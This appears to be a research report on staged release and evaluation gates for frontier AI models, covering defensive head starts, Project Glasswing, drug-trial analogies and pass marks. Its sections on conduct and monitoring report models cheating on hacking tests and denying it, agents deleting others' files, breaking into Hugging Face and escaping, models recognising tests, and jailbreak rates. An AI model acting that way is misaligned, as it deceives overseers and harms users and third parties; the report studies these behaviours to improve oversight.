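The case for trials is sound when a small trial is both safe and informative, and Guerreiro and colleagues largely assume that it is. In their economic model, harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so a few users can do only a little damage. But a single thief with access to an AI model that finds software flaws could do a great deal. In the economic model, the first few users also provide the most information and a trial has no fixed cost, so some trial is worthwhile whenever full release looks too risky. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that with a fixed cost, it would be best neither to test nor to release some products.

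Their treatment of irreversible release is less useful. They represent it by giving the second period no weight, so the regulator approves any release with a positive expected net benefit. This leaves out the option that matters most to a lab thinking of publishing a model's weights, which is to run the model as a service first and decide later.

### Deploying, piloting and waiting

Companies that adopt AI face a similar choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares three actions for a company that expects the technology to improve. Full deployment earns money now, but the installed system gains only part of the later improvement. Waiting costs nothing, but the company learns nothing from it. A pilot costs a little and earns nothing directly, but it builds skill that the company can use if it deploys later.

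A pilot is better than waiting if its cost p satisfies

p ≤ δ × E[max(A(k + ℓ)M − I, 0) − max(AkM − I, 0)]

where k is the company's present skill, ℓ is what the pilot adds, M is next period's technology, A is the scale of the task, I is the cost of full deployment and δ is the discount factor. The pilot has value only through the later decision. If the company would not deploy even with the extra skill, the right-hand side is zero, as with a test that cannot change a release decision.

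Tewari gives an example with invented values, in which the pilot costs 0.12 and the technology is expected to improve from 1 to 1.8.

| Share of later improvement that today's system captures | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |

The skill gained from the pilot is worth 0.223, nearly twice its cost. Even so, the company should deploy at once if its system will be easy to upgrade.

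This model counts a buyer's profits but not harm to outsiders, so a lab cannot use it to decide when to release. Tewari, who works for an investment firm focused on AI, also assumes that the company knows in advance how much a pilot will teach it. The emphasis on learning that outlasts the current AI model does apply to labs. A limited release that produces better monitoring tools and a catalogue of attackers' methods also helps with the next model, while a list of one model's quirks loses most of its value when that model is replaced.

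### Waiting for better defences

Even if the lab learns nothing from a delay, the delay can give defenders time to use the new model to find and fix software flaws, which reduces the harm that a later general release would do.

*The Oracle's Gambit* calculates how many weeks of head start defenders should get while attackers have only the previous model. Each week, both sides try to complete the next step on a flaw. Attackers must either find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from a published patch. Defenders must find the flaw, then build, test and ship a patch. Users then take about nine weeks to install it.

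The paper's estimated success rates imply the following average times for a single flaw.

| Task | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Attackers build a working exploit with Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 |
| Attackers build one with the older Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 |
| Defenders have a tested patch with Mythos Preview | 9.2 |

If both sides get Mythos Preview at the same time, attackers finish about two weeks before the patch is ready. If defenders have Mythos Preview while attackers have to use Opus 4.6, defenders finish first. Defenders therefore gain from the gap between the two models, but their losses hardly change when both sides move up together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview.

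When there are two flaws to repair, the best head start is 24 weeks, which cuts the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with public release. When there is only one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks. A head start remains the best policy in 80 to 95% of simulations that vary the models' estimated abilities.

The case for some head start is much stronger than the case for 168 days. The researchers had no data on what delay costs the lab, so they chose a value from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the whole period. A higher cost gives a shorter window. The window also doubles when there are two flaws instead of one, and the calculation stops at three, so it gives little guidance for software with thousands. The calculation also assumes that every defender gets access and that attackers cannot obtain an equally good model elsewhere.

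Defenders also have to use the time. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs only one to break in. A period of exclusive access gives the bank time to repair flaws, and the bank's liability for a breach determines how hard it works during that time.

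Making the bank liable for only part of the harm can be better than making it liable for all of it. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws soon will hurry, and the bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents. A longer head start justifies higher liability, because the bank can do more of its work before the attacker can respond, and a long enough one makes full liability best. If wider access to the model is very valuable, a shorter head start with weaker liability can be the better policy. Gans also finds that when both sides become better at searching, staged access becomes the right choice in more cases, but the head start need not be longer.

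Gans derives these results for a bank with little initial exposure to attack. They may not hold for an organisation with a large backlog of flaws. The bank also repairs its own software, while most organisations depend on a vendor for the patch. For them, liability on the user would have to work through pressure on the vendor.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme of early access to Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes who took part. The twelve launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself, and many had already used the model for several weeks. More than 40 unnamed organisations that maintain critical software also got access. IBM announced in May that it had joined, and roughly 150 more organisations joined on 2 June.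 Chinese and Russian companies could not take part, and independent researchers who hunt for flaws did not receive the model.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Glasswing as an example of their limited trial, which is meant to reveal risks before a wider release. Glasswing fits the models of a defensive head start better. Partners received the AI model for defensive work on their own and open-source software, and the way vetted security teams use it reveals little about how criminals would. Anthropic also said at the start that it would not make this AI model generally available.

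The launch partners had an eight-week lead over the June group, plus the weeks before the announcement. About nine weeks after the launch, Anthropic released Fable 5, the public counterpart of the newer Mythos 5. Attackers can also turn to other models, which limits how long such a lead can last. Mosk cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which the best Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, a lead of 168 days is near the limit of what a lab could provide by restricting its own model.

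Partners found many flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* cites Mozilla as saying it found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. Mosk compared the twelve launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms and found that access raised disclosures by about 120%, or 36 flaws per firm each month. Flaws that firms credited to their own teams rose from about 4 a month to 32.

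The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Against 26 large non-Chinese firms, disclosures rose by only about 40%, and that estimate is less certain. The period also ends in May, before much of the increase. Both comparisons show an increase, and a placebo test that moved the launch back a year found no effect.

Fixing kept pace for the flaws that Mosk could track. Before the launch, participating vendors typically took about 109 days to fix a flaw reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes on outside researchers' findings. They were no slower afterwards, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package software for users, still took a median of one day to pass on a fix.

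These figures leave out flaws that nobody has yet fixed or disclosed. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the thirteen firms. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 would take nearly two years, although the 10,000 may cover more organisations than those thirteen. Checking and repairing flaws was probably the bottleneck, so a longer head start without more engineers would reduce the backlog only slowly.

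The data do not show that the programme reduced attacks. The share of participating firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms, but if disclosures more than double and attackers exploit the same number of flaws, the share falls by more than half anyway. Mosk found no change in the number exploited when he compared the participants with the large non-Chinese firms. The programme therefore did not visibly help attackers, which was a real worry about publishing so many flaws. The data also do not show whether users installed the patches.

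The results support the idea in *The Oracle's Gambit* that exclusive access helps defenders repair more, but they do not test the paper's 24-week figure. A vendor that needs 109 days to produce a fix and then nine weeks to install it would take more than 24 weeks. Mozilla's result suggests that some vendors could need far less time.

The programme is an even weaker test of Gans's model, because Anthropic offered partners usage credits and nobody changed their liability. Large vendors fixed many more flaws without new legal pressure. Mosk also found no sign of the rush by attackers that Gans predicts, but attackers may have lacked a model good enough for such a rush.

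### When to close a stage

Suppose a lab would be willing to move to general release today. It should keep the current stage open for another month only if

I + F + s > g + c

I is the value of the information expected from the month, and F is the expected harm that the month's repairs would remove from general release. The limited stage itself has a net benefit of s. Delaying general release loses a month of its benefit, g, and running the tests costs c.

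Suppose testing has finished, so I and c are zero. General release today would cause expected harm of 40 through unrepaired software, and partners remove a quarter of the remaining harm each month. The limited stage brings a benefit of 3 a month and general release would bring 8, so each month of delay forgoes 5.

| Month | Expected harm at the start | Harm removed during the month | Cost of delay | Keep the stage open? |
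|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | 30 | 7.5 | 5 | Yes |
| 3 | 22.5 | 5.6 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 16.9 | 4.2 | 5 | No |

The lab should close the stage after three months, although 16.9 of expected harm remains. If partners removed only a tenth of the harm each month, the first month would remove 4 and the lab should not wait at all. When repairs are slow, the lab should therefore change the stage before extending it, for example by paying for more engineers or admitting more software maintainers. If attackers get an equally capable model elsewhere, F drops towards zero, because holding back the lab's model no longer protects the unrepaired software.

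If general release would do more harm than good today, delaying it gives up no net benefit, so g is zero. The lab should then keep the stage open as long as the expected progress is worth the running costs. It should stop if nothing likely to happen in the stage could make general release worthwhile and the stage does not cover its own costs.

Looking only one month ahead can also mislead when the benefits arrive all at once. A three-month study may produce no results until the end, so a lab that judged each month separately would cancel it after the first. The lab should compare the value of the finished study with the cost of all the remaining months.

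Tewari recommends that companies decide before a pilot which results would lead to deployment and which would end the project. A lab should do the same before it opens a stage, and set a date for the decision. If it wants an extension when that date comes, it should name the test result or repairs it expects from the extra time.

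## Choosing what the gates measure

Once a lab has decided which result it is waiting for, it still has to ask how well that result predicts what will happen in real use. Drug researchers call this predictive validity. It is hard to measure, and drug companies have often neglected it in favour of testing more candidates.

### Better tests or more tests

Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold, even though researchers' tools improved greatly. Scannell and Bosley (2016) note in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s. The cost of screening them against a target then fell tenfold. They suspect that the screening tests meanwhile became worse at predicting what happens in patients.

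In their model, each candidate has a test score Y and a true outcome R, such as its effect in patients. Both follow bell curves, and predictive validity is the correlation between them. The company develops candidates that score at least y\*, and a candidate is a real success if its outcome reaches r\*. The share of chosen candidates that succeed is

P(Y ≥ y\* and R ≥ r\*) / P(Y ≥ y\*)

Screening more candidates allows the company to set a higher y\*. Suppose one candidate in 100 would really succeed. The model then gives these success rates among the chosen candidates:

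| Correlation between test and outcome | Company picks the best 1 in 10,000 | Company picks the best 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 67% |

With a correlation of 0.5 and 10,000 candidates, screening ten times as many candidates raises the success rate by 11 percentage points, while raising the correlation by 0.1 raises it by 17. With a very poor test, extra screening achieves almost nothing. Scannell and Bosley found that raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than a tenfold increase in screening across much of the range they studied.

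Adding more mediocre tests doesn't solve the problem either. In another of their examples, a tenth of candidates are real successes and each test passes the top tenth. With one test at a correlation of 0.9, the company screens 14 candidates for each success it finds. It must screen 33 with two tests at 0.7, and 70 with three at 0.6, because each imperfect test rejects some good candidates.

These exact numbers don't carry over to AI. A lab chooses among a handful of models, not 100,000, and Scannell and Bosley say their results would differ where successes are common. But the distinction between consistency and validity still applies. If a lab runs 10,000 test prompts instead of 1,000, it gets a more consistent score, but the prompts don't resemble real use any more closely. Managers tend to increase the number of prompts because it is easy to report, whereas predictive validity is, in Scannell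 and Bosley's words, "an educated guess at best".

### Benchmarks as surrogate endpoints

Drug trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, a marker that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Blood pressure, for example, stands in for strokes because a drug's effect on it shows up years earlier. An AI benchmark is also a surrogate, because a lab wants to know how much harm a release will do and measures a test score instead.

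The best-known surrogate that failed was the extra heartbeat. After a heart attack, patients with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the beats, without evidence that the drugs prevented deaths, according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did, with 755 patients taking one of two such drugs and 743 taking a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the investigators stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months, because those on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo. Deaths from irregular heartbeats were 3.6 times as frequent.

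Blood pressure was a much better surrogate. In the SHEP trial of 1991, which *Surrogate endpoints* cites alongside CAST, drugs that lowered blood pressure also reduced strokes in older people by about a third.

*Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* lists three kinds of evidence for a surrogate endpoint, taken from international guidelines: a plausible biological link, studies showing that the marker predicts the outcome, and trials showing that changing the marker with treatment changes the outcome to match. Both markers predicted the outcome in untreated patients, but extra heartbeats lacked the evidence from treatment trials.

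Most AI benchmarks lack it too. Suppose models that fail a safety benchmark also cause more trouble in use, and a lab trains its next model until it passes. The training may have removed the cause of the trouble, or only the behaviour that the benchmark detects. To find out, the lab has to compare the model's conduct in real use before and after the training. A benchmark the lab used during training is therefore weaker evidence at a gate than one it kept aside.

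A surrogate is also valid only for the cases where someone has checked it. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for extending the CAST result to heart conditions that were not part of the trial. Similarly, a benchmark that predicts how a chatbot behaves may be a poor predictor for an agent with access to a company's servers.

### Dangerous capability

Capability tests show what a model could do for a determined user, or by itself, if nothing stopped it. They predict the worst harm better than the likely harm. They suit the earliest gates, where the lab decides how much protection the model needs before staff use it.

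OpenAI's assessment of Astra is the most detailed recent example. A model reaches the company's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) left open whether Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI concluded in September, after further tests, that Astra had reached it.

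Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. The model may have seen the answers in training, and a stronger successor could not score higher, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

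The expert-led tests are the strongest evidence here because breaking into real software is close to the harm. But they show what Astra can do with the access that OpenAI reserves for vetted defenders, so they don't establish what a member of the public could get from it.

Cheating can inflate capability scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but honestly solved only 26.1%. In the other passes they cheated, for example by looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own infrastructure. Strict warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of attempts, but four models cheated more after a warning. A lab that counts only passes will overrate a model's hacking skill and miss a sign of bad conduct.

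Even an honest score may overstate what people can do with the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

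Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

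These models had done very well on biology benchmarks, so the trial is good evidence that such benchmarks overstate how much the models help beginners. But it is poor evidence that the help was negligible, because there were so few successes that the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. The trial also covered only beginners using models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with a current model.

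A trial like this is too slow to serve as a gate. The results came out six months after the last session, and by then the labs had released newer models. It is more useful for calibrating benchmarks. If labs ran one every year or so, they could check whether the models that score highest on a benchmark also help people most, and rely on the benchmarks where this is true.

### Strength of safeguards

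Once a lab knows that a model could do serious harm, it needs to know how hard it is to make the model do it. Safeguard tests measure this, and they suit every gate that gives new outsiders access except the one before the lab publishes the weights.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan publishes similar tests of many labs' models. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would get help from Astra at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%.

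A success rate per attempt can be very misleading because attackers try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. But attempts aren't independent, and attackers differ. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models, and 2.8% of the messages got past a safeguard. Three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, while the rest averaged 133 successes each, so the overall rate describes neither group. For a gate, the lab should find out how long its best attackers need to succeed and whether they can turn one success into a method that works every time.

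Safeguards also stop legitimate work. OpenAI expected its protections for Astra to cause more friction than it ultimately wants, including for people defending their own systems. A lab should therefore count wrongly refused requests in the same tests, because otherwise it could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

### The model's own conduct

A model can cause harm that nobody asked for. Tests of conduct check whether it cheats, exceeds its permissions or hides what it did during an assigned task. The lab needs the results before internal deployment, and again whenever the model gets more powerful tools.

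Capability tests can't replace them. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). CyberScoop reports that the tendency to cheat was unrelated to capability, and that the researchers attributed it to how developers had trained the models.

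Gray Swan tests whether agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one, an agent told to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. These are some of the results for the 20 models that Gray Swan had tested by early December 2026.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
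|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the ranking mean little. Large differences are informative, even between models from the same company. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a lab can't assume a new model will behave like its last one. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and keeps its scenarios private, which stops developers from training on them. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

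A lab can use a rate measured in tempting scenarios to compare models, but it can't multiply 0.8% by its daily number of ordinary tasks to predict how many will go wrong.

OpenAI built its own conduct test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which that happened and added surrounding systems as bait, which a model could attack instead of solving the problem. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra improved on the known failure, but later in September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over unauthorised behaviour. A good conduct result should therefore expire when the lab retrains the model.

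Testing a model's conduct can itself be dangerous. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker reports a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. The lab therefore has to contain the model during these tests, even though they are meant to show how it would behave without containment.

### When a model recognises a test

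All conduct tests assume that a model behaves the same under test as in use, but many models can tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They measured the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

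This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or act differently as a result. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit, assuming that the models answer honestly. The real records also came from public sources and may differ from any lab's actual traffic.

A model that recognizes it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. It may behave well because it is being observed, which hides a danger, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences, which creates a false alarm. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether one leading model was misaligned because the model so often said that it was under test.

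Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often a model recognises a test, since it can do so without mentioning it. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each benchmark's safety results alongside a measure of how recognisable the benchmark is, which would help outsiders decide how much weight to give a pass. A lab can also rely more on evidence from ordinary work, where there is no test to recognise.

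### How well people can monitor the model

If a lab can't be sure how a model will behave, it can at least check whether people would notice misbehaviour in time to stop it. This check predicts how far an incident would progress. It belongs before internal deployment, because staff use is safe only if monitoring already works.

OpenAI's monitors for Astra read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and automatically stop work that looks unauthorised. The reasoning can reveal a plan before the model acts on it, but it is an incomplete record, because a model may notice that it is being evaluated without saying so. Li and colleagues cite research by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in up to a third of some test runs, while models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned it less than 1% of the time.

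The best test is a drill in which staff plant violations in the model's ordinary work without warning the people on duty, then record what share the monitors catch and how long it takes to halt the job. The time to halt matters as much as the share caught, as OpenAI's slow response to the September escape showed. Drills are misleading if they include only familiar violations, so someone outside the monitoring team should invent the violations.

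Gates should also measure how often monitors raise false alarms. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors might interrupt legitimate tasks, especially long ones. ChatGPT users can review the action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software, the task stops.

### Incidents during limited use

Incidents are the closest thing a staged release has to a clinical outcome. They come from real tasks and include failures that nobody thought to test for, so they are the natural measure for the gate between release to selected partners and general release.

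Public collections of incidents show what to look for but not how often it happens. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and took steps to hide something. A larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has 3,607 user reports, of which an AI classifier rated 40.7% as negligible and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many tasks went well. A rise in the count could mean worse models, more users or more people willing to complain.

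A lab running a limited release can do better because it controls access. It knows how many tasks the partners ran, and it can require them to report every incident, including near misses. It should also check a sample of the tasks that drew no complaint, since a user who never notices a deleted file won't report it.

The main weakness is that partners are not attackers, so for misuse the lab still has to rely on safeguard tests.

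### Readiness of outside defenders

The same model does less harm if the world has prepared for it. Readiness measures the state of everyone else's defences, which helps predict how much damage a general release would do once safeguards fail.

The number of flaws that defenders have found is easy to measure but is a poor surrogate for safety. A flaw remains dangerous until somebody writes a patch and users install it, so counting the thousands of flaws that Glasswing's partners found doesn't measure how many machines became safer.

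A more direct measure is how many of the attacks the model built a few months ago still work against software as people actually run it. If most still do, the head start has not yet achieved much. This measure covers only flaws the model has already found, so the lab should also let the model search again and record how much longer it takes to find a new flaw. Readiness is a suitable measure for the gate before general release.

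### Two failures in the running illustration

In the running example, gate one catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones. This is a demanding assumption, because it requires a correlation of about 0.9 between test scores and real danger if both follow bell curves, as in Scannell and Bosley's model.

Suppose the correlation is really about 0.6. With the same false alarm rate, gate one then catches only 50% of dangerous models. Of 10,000 candidates, 8,100 safe models and 500 dangerous ones pass. If gate one is the only gate, its value is

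0.86 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,500 − 5 = 6

instead of 62. Below a sensitivity of about 46%, the gate no longer earns back its cost of 5. Recognition of tests could do this much damage by itself: gate one's sensitivity would fall to 50% if 44% of the dangerous models that it would otherwise catch recognised the test and behaved well during it.

The other failure is a shared blind spot. Gate two is supposed to catch 80% of the dangerous models that gate one missed. Suppose it catches none of them, because both gates look for the same signs. It still wrongly stops 5% of safe models and still delays the release. The value of the two-gate plan is then

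−5 + (0.82 × 10 − 0.01 × 30) + (0.7795 × 90 − 0.01 × 1,500) = 58

which is less than the 62 from gate one alone. The lab would also be overconfident. It would believe that 0.26% of the models it approved were dangerous, when the true share was 1.28%.

| Sensitivity of gate one | Gate one only | Both gates, gate two catches 80% of what gate one missed | Both gates, gate two catches none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
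| 90% | 62 | 69.3 | 58.1 |
| 50% | 6 | 57.3 | 0.9 |

An independent second gate is therefore valuable insurance against a weak first gate. It adds only 7.3 when gate one works as planned, but 51 when gate one is weak. If the two gates share a blind spot, the plan loses nearly all its value when gate one is weak.

If gate one catches 90% of dangerous models, gate two must catch at least 28% of those that gate one misses to be worth having. Gate two's catch rate among all dangerous models is a poor guide to this, because it includes the obvious ones that both gates catch. The lab can estimate the rate among missed models by building a varied set of deliberately flawed models, discarding those that gate one catches and submitting the rest to gate two.

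Scannell and Bosley found the same problem in drug screening. Adding a second test can lower the share of chosen candidates that succeed if the test closely tracks the first one but only weakly tracks the outcome. Agreement between two tests therefore doesn't prove that either is valid. The remedy is to base gate two on a different kind of evidence, such as partners' incidents, instead of a longer version of gate one's benchmark. However, fewer safe models will do well on several unrelated measures, so the lab will have to investigate more false alarms.

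### Matching measures to gates

Each measure belongs at a gate where its result can still change the decision. The illustration has two gates, and the table adds one before internal deployment and one before publishing weights.

| Gate | Measures that should carry most weight | Evidence to ask for | Result that should not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before internal deployment | Dangerous capability, conduct, monitoring | Expert-led tests on real systems, audited for cheating; surprise drills with times to halt | A good score on a benchmark that the lab used in training |
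| Before selected partners (gate one) | Strength of safeguards, conduct with the partners' tools | Time that skilled attackers need; incidents from staff use | A low average break rate per attempt |
| Before general release (gate two) | Incidents during limited use, safeguards against new attacks, readiness of defenders | Incidents per task, with checks on tasks nobody complained about; old attacks that still work on installed software | A quiet period with vetted partners |
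| Before publishing weights | Dangerous capability without safeguards, readiness of defenders | Tests after experts have retrained the model to be as dangerous as they can make it | Any result that depends on refusals or monitoring |

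## Setting the pass mark and deciding who can stop a release

A lab can use a measurement to stop a release only if it has decided which results are bad enough. It therefore needs a pass mark and someone with the authority to apply it when colleagues would rather launch.

### Deriving the pass mark from the two errors

A gate can stop a safe model, which loses the benefit of release, B. It can also let a dangerous model through, which loses the harm H minus the benefit, since even a dangerous model is useful to most people. If p is the chance of danger that remains after testing, the lab should release when

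p × (H − B) < (1 − p) × B

which simplifies to

p < B/H

In the running example, B/H is 100/1,500, or 6.7%, the same threshold that determined which tests were worth running. The loss from a wrong release is 14 times the loss from a wrong stop, so the lab should be willing to stop up to 14 safe models to prevent the release of one dangerous model.

This pass mark is a chance of danger, so the lab still has to convert it into a test result. A result multiplies the odds of danger by the rate at which dangerous models get that result divided by the rate at which safe models do. A model in the illustration starts with odds of 1 to 9 and needs odds below 1 to 14, so this ratio must be below 0.64. Passing gate one has a ratio of 0.10/0.90, or 0.11, which is well below that limit. But a model that starts with a 40% chance of danger needs a ratio below 0.107, so the same pass is not quite enough.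 A lab that reuses last year's cut-off on a riskier model therefore accepts a higher chance of danger than it did before.

The exact cut-off matters less than this. Suppose gate one produces a score, and the scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves of equal width. The best cut-off then catches 92.7% of dangerous models instead of 90%, and stops 13.4% of safe ones instead of 10%. If gate one is the only gate, using this cut-off raises the plan's value from 62 to just under 63.

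What counts as harm matters far more. A lab that can lose at most 200 from a bad release would accept any chance of danger below 100/200, or 50%.

### How drug thresholds would vary with the disease

Drug regulators usually fix one of the two errors in advance. By convention, a useless drug should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, choose the threshold that minimises the expected cost of both errors. In outline,

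expected cost = P(useless) × α × C₁ + P(works) × β × C₂

Here α is the chance of approving a useless drug and β the chance of rejecting one that works. C₁ is the harm to patients from a useless drug, and C₂ is the harm from going without one that works. For a trial of a given size, a lower α means a higher β. Isakov and colleagues set the relative sizes of C₁ and C₂ using American data on the burden of each disease.

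*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version of the work, gives a best threshold of 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective therapy. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold is stricter than 2.5%. The same method gives 3.2% for a hypothetical trial of a heart failure device with 600 patients in each group.

A simplified calculation shows where such differences come from. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, and the trial would detect a working drug 80% of the time at the usual 2.5% significance threshold.

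| Rejecting a good drug, compared with approving a useless one | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| Ten times as bad | 28% |
| Equally bad | 8% |
| About a fifth as bad | 2.5% |
| A tenth as bad | 1.3% |

So the conventional threshold contains a value judgement. In a trial like this one, it is right only if approving a useless drug is about five times as bad as rejecting a good one.

The formula treats the share of useless drugs as fixed. If regulators announced a looser threshold, companies might submit weaker drugs, and the best threshold would then be stricter than the one the formula gives. AI labs could respond to a lenient pass mark in the same way.

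For AI, the severe harm usually comes from releasing a model that should have been stopped, so the more severe the harm, the stricter the pass mark should be. A model that defenders urgently need is closer to the pancreatic cancer case, because stopping its release also does serious harm.

### When the harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten

Nobody can estimate the harm from a dangerous model precisely. The table shows what happens in the running illustration if the true figure is 150 or 15,000 instead of 1,500.

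| Harm from a dangerous model | Pass mark | Untested model (10% dangerous) | Passed gate one (1.22%) | Passed both gates (0.26%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 67% | Release | Release | Release |
| 1,500 | 6.7% | Stop | Release | Release |
| 15,000 | 0.67% | Stop | Stop | Release |

The delay at gate two cuts the benefit to 90, which lowers the marks in the last column by a tenth but changes no decisions. Gate two added little to the plan's value with the original numbers. It is more useful here because a model that has passed both gates is worth releasing at any of the three levels of harm.

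If the lab can't tell which level of harm is right, it should divide by the average, not the middle estimate. If the three levels are equally likely, the average is 5,550 and the pass mark is 1.8%. A lab that used the middle estimate of 1,500 would set a pass mark nearly four times too loose.

For a model that has passed gate one and could go straight to general release, learning the true harm first would be worth 27.6. Once the model has passed both gates, learning the harm would be worth nothing, because the lab would release the model whatever it learned.

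OpenAI's public documents use two different scales of harm. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. For the same benefit, the larger financial loss would require a pass mark at least a hundred times stricter. OpenAI instead asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves the pass mark to the judgement of whoever decides.

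### Why the owner of a project should not judge it

*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) compared young drug companies, which had never brought a drug to market, with mature ones, using 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. The young companies were more likely to move a drug from phase 1 to phase 2. But their phase 2 results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach phase 3 or win approval.

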